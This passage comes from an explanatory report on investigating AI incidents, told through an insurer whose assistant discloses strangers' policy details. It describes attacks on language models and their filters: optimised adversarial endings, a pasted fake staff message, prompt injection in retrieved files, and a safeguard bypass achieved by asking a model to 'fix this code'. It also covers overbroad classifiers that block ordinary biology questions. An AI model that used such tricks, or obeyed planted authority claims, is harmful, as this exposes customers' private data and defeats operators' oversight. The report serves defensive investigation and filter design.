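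Honest customers also rephrase when an assistant refuses or misunderstands, and people writing in a second language may do so often. A reviewer can learn more by reading the attempts in order than by counting them. Someone who has been misunderstood tends to add a policy number or ask a simpler question. Someone who asks about a neighbour's payout while claiming to be the neighbour's daughter, then his solicitor, then a member of the insurer's staff is changing the story to get past the refusal.

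Attackers can also refine their inputs where the operator can't see them. The machine-optimised endings in Leong's main experiments come from a search that uses the classifier's internal calculations, so the attacker runs it on a private copy of the classifier and the operator receives only the finished text. Prompt injection may also leave no earlier versions for the operator to find, because the attacker plants the text once and waits for an agent to read it.

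### Strange text and fragile failures

Text that is improbable as language is good evidence of a machine-optimised attack, but fluent text is poor evidence of innocence.

A model trained mostly on English may predict a Welsh sentence poorly, even when the request is ordinary. Attackers sometimes choose a rare language to get past safeguards, but other people get past them unintentionally by writing in their own language. Hawkins and colleagues excluded these "unintentional" jailbreaks from their study, so we can't tell from their results how well a classifier would handle them. The insurer should check whether the customer normally writes in Welsh and whether the request is ordinary once translated. There is more reason for suspicion if a customer who has written in English for years switches to Welsh just after a refusal.

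A failure that depends on a few odd words is another clue. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, describe a test that replaces one token at a time with a neutral symbol and lets the model answer again. A judge gives each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and then

effect of a token = |judge(original) − judge(token replaced)|.

An effect of 1 means that the failure depended on that token. According to Zhao and colleagues, the test often shows that only a few tokens make a jailbreak work.

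In Leong's data, the software that cut texts after 1,000 characters accidentally removed the optimised endings from four of the 22 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa. The classifier scored the 18 intact attacks at about 0.01, or almost certainly safe, and the four without endings between 0.75 and 1.00.

Ordinary failures can disappear just as easily after a small change in wording. If the insurer's lookup tool confuses two brothers, changing their surname in the conversation may stop the disclosure, even though neither brother attempted an attack. A failure can also disappear because the model's output varies randomly. The investigator therefore has to repeat the test and check which words the failure depends on. Dependence on a meaningless string at the end of a request is stronger evidence of an attack than dependence on a surname, which has an obvious role in a request about a policy.

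Hand-written jailbreaks usually still work when reworded, so a failure that persists after rewording doesn't rule out an attack. Deleting the fake staff message prevented most of the violations in its group, but the size of that effect doesn't prove an attack, because a genuine memo from a careless manager could have had the same effect.

### Disagreement between two classifiers

An attack tailored to one classifier may not fool another. Leong tested this by adding a 20-token ending, optimised against DeBERTa, to each of 100 harmful prompts. With the endings added, 49 prompts scored below DeBERTa's threshold for unsafe prompts, including two that had scored below it without the endings. Leong then scored the 49 with a second classifier, Llama Guard, and flagged a prompt if its two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean inputs.

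The comparison flagged 37 of the 49, or 75.5%. When the same prompts had random endings of the same length, it flagged six, which shows that the disagreement was mostly a response to the optimised attack and not to gibberish in general. When Text-Moderation replaced Llama Guard as the second classifier, the comparison flagged 46, and using both raised the total to 48. But every extra classifier adds its own false alarms, and Leong did not adjust the thresholds to compensate.

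In a separate test using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 as the two classifiers, disagreement caught only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. Both models judged the content harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78. Twenty of the prompts had endings optimised against DeBERTa, but those endings did not fool these models. The operator would still have blocked most of the prompts, because the classifiers agreed that they were harmful. Disagreement reveals only attacks that fool one classifier and not the other, so agreement is no evidence that users behaved innocently.

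An attacker with access to both classifiers can try to fool both. Leong simulated this with two versions of one model. Of 13 prompts that both versions originally rated unsafe, the attack got six past both.

Classifiers also disagree on innocent inputs, because they learn different policies and handle some kinds of text badly. The direction of the disagreement helps distinguish these cases from evasion. If the main classifier rates a short story as dangerous and the second one rates it as safe, this is probably a false alarm. When the main classifier's score is below 0.5, Leong proposes escalating the case as suspected evasion if the second classifier's score is at least 0.99, and sending it to a person if that score is between 0.5 and 0.99. These are untested rules of thumb.

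Large language models can serve as the second classifier, but a disagreement is then weaker evidence of manipulation. In another of Leong's tests, gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 attacks and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. The 20 language models in that part of the study gave nearly the same average scores to the harmful requests with and without the optimised endings. Because their scores reflected the request itself, a disagreement would indicate that the main classifier had missed something harmful, which might also happen when nobody was trying to fool it.

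The insurer would learn little about its 340 flags from this method, because the check caught those cases. The method would be more useful for the conversations that raised no flag, starting with the 30 that contained the staff message.

### Instructions inside retrieved material

In a prompt injection case, the investigator may be able to find the text the attacker wrote. This can be very strong evidence, since there is no ordinary reason for an invoice to contain instructions for an AI model to forward the customer's files. The investigator has to find the passage among thousands of log entries and then show that the agent acted on it.

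*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from one suspicious action, such as a deleted file, and goes back to the user's last request before it. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning between the two and links each action to the information that prompted it. The method then compares every action with the request to check whether the user authorised that kind of action, on that target, within those limits. It follows the unauthorised steps backwards from the suspicious action until there are no more. If the trail begins at outside material, such as a web page, the method reports the log line where that material entered. Otherwise, it doesn't call the case an attack, because the agent may have misunderstood the user or made a mistake.

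Yao and colleagues hid 600 logs of successful attacks among records of 9,000 ordinary tool calls, and their method found the exact line in 94.17% of cases. In a comparison on 100 attacks, their method found 94, the best earlier method found 76, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, working directly from the logs, found 70.

All of those cases were real attacks, so the 94% doesn't show how often the method would wrongly identify a web page as the source of an attack. A further test used 394 actions from 100 logs with no injection. In 25 of those actions the agent had still departed from the user's request, so an investigator can't infer an attack just because an agent did something its user hadn't asked for. Of the other 369, the method wrongly marked 13 (3.52%) as departures. The method also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which some operators don't have.

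Other software can identify which words were injected. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a text wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next. A classifier searches groups of these segments for instructions, and a language model then looks for nearby material that doesn't fit the rest of the text. On one set of tests, between 95% and 100% of the words the method selected belonged to the injection, and it found a similar share of the injected words. On AgentDojo, which simulates agents at work, it found 96% of the injected words in banking tasks but only 73% in tasks using the messaging service Slack. It runs only after a detector has judged the text contaminated, so it misses any attack the detector misses.

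Hostile text in the log may not have caused the failure, because the agent may have ignored it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small model to label each step of an agent's work as ordinary, the entry of an injection, an action that served the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted. The model found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection, but it did flag 2.9% of runs with innocent content that looked suspicious. Its inputs included whether the recipient of an action was among the user's known contacts, which can distinguish routine forwarding from theft. But the runs were artificial and came from a single generator, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that a simple lookup of the identities involved correctly classified 86% of them, so results on real logs could be considerably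 worse.

Innocent documents contain instructions too. A customer may write a letter asking the reader to send details of a brother's policy, and a security newsletter may quote an injection to warn people about it. So an investigator has to read the whole document and find out who wrote it and for whom.

The hostile text may also have entered long before the failure. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe a research assistant that gave a user wrong information about Nvidia's share price. The model might have made the information up, or someone might have manipulated the web pages it read or planted a false document in its knowledge base. The log was enough to rule out the first two explanations, but not to show which of 1,518 possible places in the program had loaded the false document. Cai and colleagues built a tool that connects broad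 activities, such as searching the knowledge base, to the code that carries them out. An analyst using it identified the right place in all eight of their test incidents. The analyst can then find the document itself if the program recorded what it loaded. Otherwise, developers learn only what to record next time.

### Combining the clues

Suppose one in five of the insurer's past clusters turned out to be attacks. The odds of an attack, before anyone looks at the evidence, are then 1 to 4. The investigator finds two clues in the staff-message group, with these invented likelihood ratios:

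- Shared wording is 10 times likelier under attack, which raises the odds to 10 to 4, or 2.5 to 1.
- Repeated edits after refusals are 6 times likelier under attack. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 15 to 1, a probability of 94%.

The two clues are independent if, among attacks and among innocent clusters alike, finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the other. That is doubtful, because people who have copied a template are likely to edit it when it doesn't work. Suppose 60% of attacks show repeated edits, with or without shared wording, and only 10% of innocent clusters do. Repeated edits would then multiply the odds of an attack by 60/10, or 6. But among innocent clusters with shared wording, the figure might be 40%. Once the investigator knows about the shared wording, the edits multiply the odds by only 60/40, or 1.5. The odds are then 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 to 1,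 a probability of 79%.

At 94%, the chance of being wrong is about one in 16, and at 79% it is about one in five. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one cluster in 21 had been an attack, the starting odds would be 1 to 20, and the same two clues, with the smaller factor, would raise them to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance of an attack. An operator with few past clusters can't estimate any of these numbers well, so it should try several plausible values before it accuses anyone.

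### The staff message and the relatives

The insurer has more evidence than these two clues. The staff message's author may have meant to deceive customers rather than the assistant, but a deceived customer would probably paste it only once, and these six accounts used it in 120 conversations in a day. In the invented logs, the account holders follow the message with requests for strangers' policy details and reword those requests when the assistant refuses. They were using the message to get past the rule, whatever its original purpose.

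The account holders could still be security researchers. Researchers' inputs are adversarial because they are meant to make the system fail, but the researchers may intend to report the weakness rather than exploit it. The insurer should ask its security team about authorised tests and check for reports from outside. Researchers can often demonstrate a weakness on accounts they control, so requests for the details of 80 real strangers would need a good explanation. Whether the account holders are researchers affects what the insurer does about them, but the assistant needs the same repair either way.

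The relatives wrote in their own words from their own accounts, and few of them tried again after a refusal, so both clues were missing. A missing clue is usually weaker evidence than one that is present. If half of attacks and 5% of innocent clusters have shared wording, then 50% and 95% lack it, so its absence multiplies the odds of an attack by 50/95, or about 0.53, and lowers the probability from 20% to 12%. The replays are more informative, because nearly all of the group's real violations disappeared when the requests were replayed with the old lookup tool.

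This doesn't clear everyone in the group. An impostor who pretended to be a worried son, succeeded at the first attempt and logged off would have left none of the signs in this section. To look for such impostors, the insurer can ask the policyholders whose details it disclosed whether they know the person who asked for them. It could start with the five violations that occur even with the old tool, because the tool's fault doesn't explain those.

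### Who gets the blame

Operators have a reason to call a failure an attack, because doing so shifts attention from their own decisions to someone else's behaviour and suggests that the problem will end when the attackers leave. After Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025, the first public explanation was that users were to blame, and xAI only later identified its own instructions as the cause.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In a later statement, it said the users had attacked a vulnerability that it had missed despite filters, user studies and stress tests, and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

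Microsoft therefore blamed attackers and accepted responsibility in the same statement. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, praised the company for this because she thinks responsibility should never pass to the bot itself. MIT Technology Review, however, repeated AI expert Azeem Azhar's view that Tay should have had filters for words such as "genocide" from the start. The magazine added that Microsoft should have stopped Tay from repeating users' comments, which seemed to have caused some of the trouble.

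Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue more broadly in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software that learns from the public always has this kind of vulnerability. Its developers can't know exactly what it will do, but they can know that it may do something unexpected. They argue that developers should plan for this, and that Tay's developers should at least have had people watching it closely on its first day. They also claim that this monitoring would have kept all of the offensive posts from the public. That would be true only if someone had approved each post before it appeared, which would be difficult for a chatbot that talks to thousands of people. Their argument that developers should expect unexpected behavior doesn't depend on this claim.

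Some reported attacks are real and well organised, as the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts show, so such reports shouldn't all be dismissed as excuses. But Anthropic describes its evidence in that case without publishing the underlying records, so readers have to rely on its account. The company also has an interest in the matter, since it uses the case to argue for export controls that would restrict its Chinese rivals. These are reasons to want an outside check, and other companies did corroborate some of the findings.

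A system can be defective even if someone attacked it. Fraudsters were pretending to be company staff long before chatbots existed, so the insurer should have expected someone to try it. Its assistant disclosed strangers' details because a customer had pasted in a message supposedly from staff. Even if the insurer proved that all six account holders were criminals, it would still have to stop the assistant from trusting such messages.

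## What does filtering the inputs achieve?

At the insurer, the holders of the six accounts can keep asking for strangers' details while the investigation continues. An input filter can stop many of these attempts before anyone knows why the assistant disclosed the details. It examines each input before the main model answers and can block or redirect it, for instance to a member of staff.

Microsoft's April 2026 advice on AI incidents puts filtering in the first of three stages. Within the first hour, the operator blocks known harmful inputs, applies filters and restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, the operator looks for related cases, which may number in the thousands, and extends the measures to cover them. The operator then repairs the source of the problem by updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the wider system. Microsoft accepts that this repair takes longer because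 the earlier measures are already in place.

The insurer could block the text of the fake staff message and suspend the six accounts in the first hour, then search for reworded copies over the next day. It can start blocking before it finishes investigating. But it should keep copies of the conversations it blocks, partly because a filter can keep cases out of the daily count.

### Four kinds of filter

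Filters differ in how much an attacker has to change an input to get past them. A filter that catches more variations of an attack usually also blocks more users whose inputs are ordinary.

Exact blocking compares each input with a list of forbidden passages. The 120 conversations with the staff message share a long passage of identical text, so blocking that passage would have stopped all of them. Hardly anyone would type it by accident, so the filter would wrongly block only people such as a worried customer who pastes the message to ask whether it is genuine. But an attacker can get past the filter by changing one word of the passage.

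An engineer could use pattern matching to catch many rewordings of the message, for example by blocking any text in which "authorised" appears within ten words of "staff". But that rule would also block a message from a customer whose roof has just blown off and who writes, "A member of your staff told me I was authorised to book a hotel."

Similarity matching compares embeddings, so it can catch a rewording that shares few words with the original. For embeddings a and b, a common measure is

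similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The operator blocks anything too similar to a known attack. At a threshold of 0.95, the filter might catch only near-copies, while at 0.7 it might also catch genuine emails from the insurer's claims department, because the fake message imitates them. *GuardrailAgent*, a defence that combines similarity matching with other analysis, shows why an operator might not want to rely on similarity alone. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), reworded attacks got past the similarity matching more often, but the whole system's detection rate stayed high and even rose.

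A trained classifier can recognise some attacks unlike any in its training data, but on a busy system even a low error rate can block many legitimate conversations. The best classifier that Hawkins and colleagues trained missed 1.7% of jailbreaks and had an overall accuracy of 98.4%, which implies that it mistook about 1.5% of ordinary prompts for jailbreaks. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 1,500 conversations a day at the insurer.

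Companies can do much better with classifiers built for heavy use. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, while their new version flagged 0.05%. On 100,000 conversations, that would be 380 blocks compared with 50. In one of their designs, a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, which made the decision. Because the small classifier couldn't refuse anyone, its designers could make it oversensitive without annoying users. The larger classifier, which needed more compute, had far less traffic to process.

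### Training a filter on a few examples

A classifier normally needs many examples, but an operator facing a new attack may have only one or two. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a filter from so few examples. A language model summarises the strategy behind an observed jailbreak, then writes new prompts in the same style with different harmful aims. The operator trains the filter on these variants together with ordinary prompts.

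Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six attack strategies and three language models, each model protected by an input filter. They gave the defender a few successful examples of each strategy, then measured how many new attacks succeeded. Some new attacks used the same strategy and others an altered version of it. For example, one strategy disguised requests in a code, and its altered version used a different code.

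They compared five methods:

- text patterns written and refined by a language model
- a simple classifier that reads embeddings
- further training for Llama Guard 2, the existing input filter
- giving that filter the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt
- adding protective text to the end of the user's prompt.

Training the filter further worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on altered ones. Filtering by text patterns also cut success by a factor of more than 15 on the same strategies, but did much worse than the trained filter on altered ones.

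Much of the improvement came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded on average across both test sets. With 1,000 generated variants per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. The same increase in variants roughly halved the success rate against filters that used text patterns or the embedding classifier.

All five methods increased refusals of ordinary prompts, but the trained filter increased them the least. Peng and colleagues took the ordinary prompts for training and testing from the same public collection, and they acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly because it adapted to that collection. The insurer should therefore test any filter on its own customers' messages, including some from the storm.

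The experiment also fixed the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was looking for gaps in the new filter. Later work tested attackers who adapt. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that 93% of attacks got past one existing filter in one test, while its own filter remained effective. AISI found ways to override the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took 40 times longer for one of two models released six months apart than for the other.

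A quick response also depends on someone noticing that an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise harmful replies after sending them, and warn that the approach may not be enough when a single reply can do great damage. At the insurer, each successful request exposes a customer's details. A filter trained that evening might protect thousands of other customers, but it can't help those whose details the assistant has already disclosed.

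### The cost to ordinary users

Suppose the insurer trains a filter that stops 95% of the 120 attack conversations and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the rest. On a day with 100,000 conversations,

- attacks stopped = 0.95 × 120 = 114
- ordinary users blocked = 0.002 × 99,880 ≈ 200.

Only 114 of the 314 blocked conversations, or 36%, are attacks. The filter correctly allows 99.8% of ordinary conversations, but there are over 800 of those for every attack, so an error rate of 0.2% still produces more wrong blocks than right ones. Since most blocks are wrong, the insurer shouldn't suspend an account just because the filter has blocked one of its messages.

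Some of the attacks the filter stops would have failed anyway, since only 80 of the 120 conversations led to a real privacy violation. If the filter catches both kinds of attack at the same rate, it prevents 76 violations, and the insurer blocks between two and three ordinary users for each violation prevented.

Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what happens to the people the filter blocks. If it transfers them to staff and each conversation takes five minutes, 200 wrong blocks a day add about 17 hours of work. If it ends the chat, someone with water coming through the ceiling may not get help.

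The wrong blocks probably won't be spread evenly across customers. A filter trained on a long false memo may wrongly block customers who paste in a letter. If 2,000 customers a day paste in letters and receive all 200 wrong blocks, one in ten of them can't use the assistant, even though the overall error rate is still 0.2%.

The filter would also keep blocking ordinary users after the attackers leave. Over the next 30 days, it would block about 6,000 of them and might stop no attacks. The insurer could start with an exact block, which would have stopped all 120 conversations that day without blocking anyone else, and add the trained filter only if reworded messages appear. It should also decide in advance when to review the filter, since people who are wrongly blocked may not complain.

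### Fable 5 and the 99%

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a company can block a known technique quickly, but that judging the result is hard. Anthropic released the model on June 9 with filters meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted security partners.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

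Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon findings and described the technique in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and some in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

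People disagreed about how serious this was. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon was mainly concerned about the model's ability to write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams use these to understand and fix vulnerabilities, but they can also help attackers. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, a complaint about the company's conduct as well as the technique.

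Anthropic called the bypass narrow and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris agreed the technique was easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. About 100 security leaders called on the government to reverse the ban (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

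Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same things. Several of them, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were able to find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the cases in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because easy examples don't show what Fable 5 would do if someone used the same request on harder code. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models.

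The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives the same figure. Anthropic also reports that US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

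The 99% applies only to one technique, and may not hold even for altered versions of it. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the best filter let through about 16 times as many attacks when the strategies changed, though it still stopped most of them.

The figure also doesn't account for the effect on ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. Some increase was hard to avoid because programmers often ask models to fix code. In a later post about its safeguards, Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the harmless uses its classifiers aren't meant to block.

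A user whose request is blocked can also get an answer from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic redirects blocked requests there. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, so unless its safeguards intervene, the user might still get much of the result in the Amazon report. Redirecting requests makes sense if the aim is to keep people from using Fable 5's additional abilities, but the 99% doesn't measure the share of harmful results prevented.

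Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary should then reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model, and also launched the model with a very broad biology filter, which it later narrowed. Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only requests in the margin. If that is right, the margin worked as intended. The margin is now wider, so it blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers.

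### Deciding how urgently to respond

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a serious jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that just after the launch, Anthropic had argued that a separate claim by a hacker was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that companies and governments can agree on which findings need an immediate response.

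The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
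- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain the technique.

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

The choice of comparison is therefore very important. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The finding would have been serious then, when no other tool could detect the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner does.

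The Amazon technique would probably also score zero under Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, however easy it is to use. An official who worried about what it might reveal next would dispute that score. Anthropic also has an interest in a scale that rates its own incident as minor, which is a reason for others to help decide the scores.

The insurer can't use a scale for cyberattacks directly, but it can ask similar questions. The staff message gives an attacker private details that are hard to get elsewhere, works on one stranger's policy after another, takes seconds to paste, and is already circulating. Each of these is a reason to apply a filter within the hour, even though it will make mistakes.

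### When a filter is the lasting remedy

A filter is a reasonable permanent remedy when harmful inputs will keep coming and the operator can't remove the weakness they exploit, as with prompt injection. An insurer that uses a model hosted by another company also can't remove the weakness if the fault is in the model itself. A permanent filter also makes sense when few honest users want what it blocks, such as detailed instructions for making weapons.

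If the fault was a gap in the old classifier, as Anthropic concluded about Fable 5, a better classifier can also count as a repair at the source, which is Microsoft's third stage. The fake staff message relies on two other weaknesses. The assistant can look up strangers' records, and it treats a claim pasted into the chat as permission to disclose them. A new filter would fix neither, so another attacker could still exploit them with a different story.

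The insurer could instead make the lookup tool return only records that the logged-in customer has permission to see. A false memo would then be useless however its author worded it, because the assistant wouldn't have the strangers' details to disclose. The tool would have to identify customers reliably, because it could return the wrong record if it relied on the same faulty matching that mixes up relatives.

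An input filter is the wrong remedy for the relatives' questions, because the questions are legitimate and nearly all the real violations depend on the new lookup tool. The insurer could reduce the violations by blocking everyone who asks about a family member's claim, but that would also turn away people authorized to handle the claim and people the assistant would have answered properly. The tool would still mix up family members, and a customer who asked only about his own policy might receive his brother's details.

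The insurer might still redirect relatives to staff for a few hours while engineers prepare a fix, provided the staff don't rely on the same tool. If the engineers can restore the old tool within the hour, this temporary filter may be unnecessary.

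## What does revising the rule achieve?

The wording of the rule caused the insurer's 60 flags on proper replies to relatives with authority on record, so neither an input filter nor a repaired lookup tool is the right remedy.

### Four changes that look alike

When an operator announces that it has updated a safeguard, it may have done any of four things:

- rewritten the rule, for example from "give no details of another person's policy" to "give details of a policy only to people entitled to them"
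- added an exception and left the rest of the rule alone
- retrained the check on examples labelled under the new wording
- moved the check's threshold.

Only the first two change which replies break the rule. Retraining and threshold changes affect only what the check reports.

| Change | Wrongly flagged cases | Real violations the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rule | Fall if the new wording fits the purpose better | Rise if the new wording is too narrow, fall if it closes a gap |
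| Adding an exception | Fall among the excepted cases | Rise if people who don't qualify can seem to |
| Retraining the check | Can fall | Can fall at the same time, or rise if the training is poor |
| Raising the threshold | Fall | Stay the same or rise |

Retraining can reduce both kinds of error because it changes the order of the scores, so a proper reply that used to score above a real violation may now score below it. Moving the threshold does not change their order. If the insurer raised the threshold until 60 flags disappeared, it would lose the 60 with the lowest scores. Those might be 25 real violations, 20 check errors and 15 proper replies to relatives. The total would be 280, the same as if the insurer had added the right exception, but the check would miss 25 privacy breaches that it used to catch.

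Revising the rule without updating the check also produces check errors. If the insurer adds an exception for authorised relatives but keeps a classifier trained on the old wording, the 60 flags will continue even though the replies no longer break the rule.

### Fable 5's biology rule

Anthropic made several of these changes together in August 2026. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which it says was deliberate. In testing, Anthropic had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't get elsewhere. Harmful and useful biology requests can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and Anthropic preferred to release the model to people in other fields in the meantime.

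Before the revision, the safeguards blocked people who asked ordinary questions. In an outside test, *fable5 classifier fpr*, they blocked 43 of the 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions put to Fable 5 (36%). They blocked every question in high-school biology and 73% of those in virology, but none in mathematics or philosophy. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. *fable5 classifier fpr* describes the blocks as a misfire. But if Anthropic meant to block nearly all biology, most of the blocks came from an overbroad rule, as the insurer's 60 flags did, and a more accurate classifier would have blocked the school questions too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) adds that some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

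Anthropic spent several weeks on the revision. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would let them through. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.

When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users should notice fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

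The 85% figure is the fall in flags, and it doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier catches. Suppose the update cut fallbacks from 1,000 to 150, and 40 of the original 1,000 were on harmful requests. That 85% reduction is consistent with very different outcomes. If all 40 are among the remaining 150, the revision removed only fallbacks on harmless requests. If harmful fallbacks also fell by 85%, only 6 remain, and Fable 5 itself now receives the other 34 harmful requests.

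On this point, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after the change, the share of remaining fallbacks that are mistakes, or the share of harmful requests that get through. The most useful figure would be the share of harmful requests, including disguised ones, that the old and new classifiers each catch when tested on the same set. If the new classifier caught all of 300 such requests, its true miss rate on similar requests would probably be below 1%. Publishing the rate wouldn't show an attacker which requests get through.

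It is also impossible to tell how much of the 85% came from each change. Anthropic describes a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones, and a boundary that now lets more requests through. The better classifier can reduce false alarms without making the system less safe, but the looser boundary gives up some of the safety margin.

### Checks that read the written rule

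An operator can apparently avoid the time retraining takes by using a check that takes the written policy as input. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends running a revised policy over content before introducing it, to find definitions that are too broad. It also advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and to include examples from both sides of the boundary. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best.

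All this assumes that the model follows the text it receives. Recent experiments have found that its verdict may change even when the rule's meaning doesn't, and that it may also give the same verdict after the meaning has changed.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied the first problem. They reworded a safety policy and kept only versions that three people agreed had the same meaning, including the same scope and exceptions. Models then judged the same records of AI agents' behaviour under the original and reworded policies. Models can also change their verdicts when nothing has changed, so the measure was

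excess flips = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on an identical rerun.

GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical reruns, which explained most of the changes that had seemed to come from the wording. Across four small models, the edits changed an average of 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate. For three of them, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions out of the sentences they qualified and into a section at the front, which changed 2.7%, 6.4% and 9.1% of verdicts beyond that rate. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, changed even more verdicts when sentences were rearranged (10.4%). GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, showed no changes beyond its rerun rate.

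Adding irrelevant text to a rule, such as version numbers or review notes, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, usually from safe to unsafe. An insurer that adds "Version 2, approved by the privacy committee" to its rule could therefore get more flags from that text alone.

The same models did respond to a real change in the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. A more lenient policy should shift verdicts in that direction, but the result doesn't establish that the verdicts changed on the correct cases.

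In other experiments, models responded much less to changes in meaning. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with altered definitions of safety. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about sensitive topics was unsafe. On prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Judged against the standard definition, the models were about as accurate without a definition as with it, which suggests that they were applying what they had learned in training.

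The models could follow unfamiliar rules when those rules didn't conflict with their training. For example, most correctly applied a rule that only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the models responded more than twice as strongly to the altered definitions. An insurer could also try neutral labels.

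This may explain why the two studies differ. Weng and colleagues made a policy more lenient overall, while Alloula and colleagues asked models to call safe what they had learned to call unsafe, and vice versa. An exception to a privacy rule could resemble either change, depending on what the insurer's model has learned about disclosing personal details.

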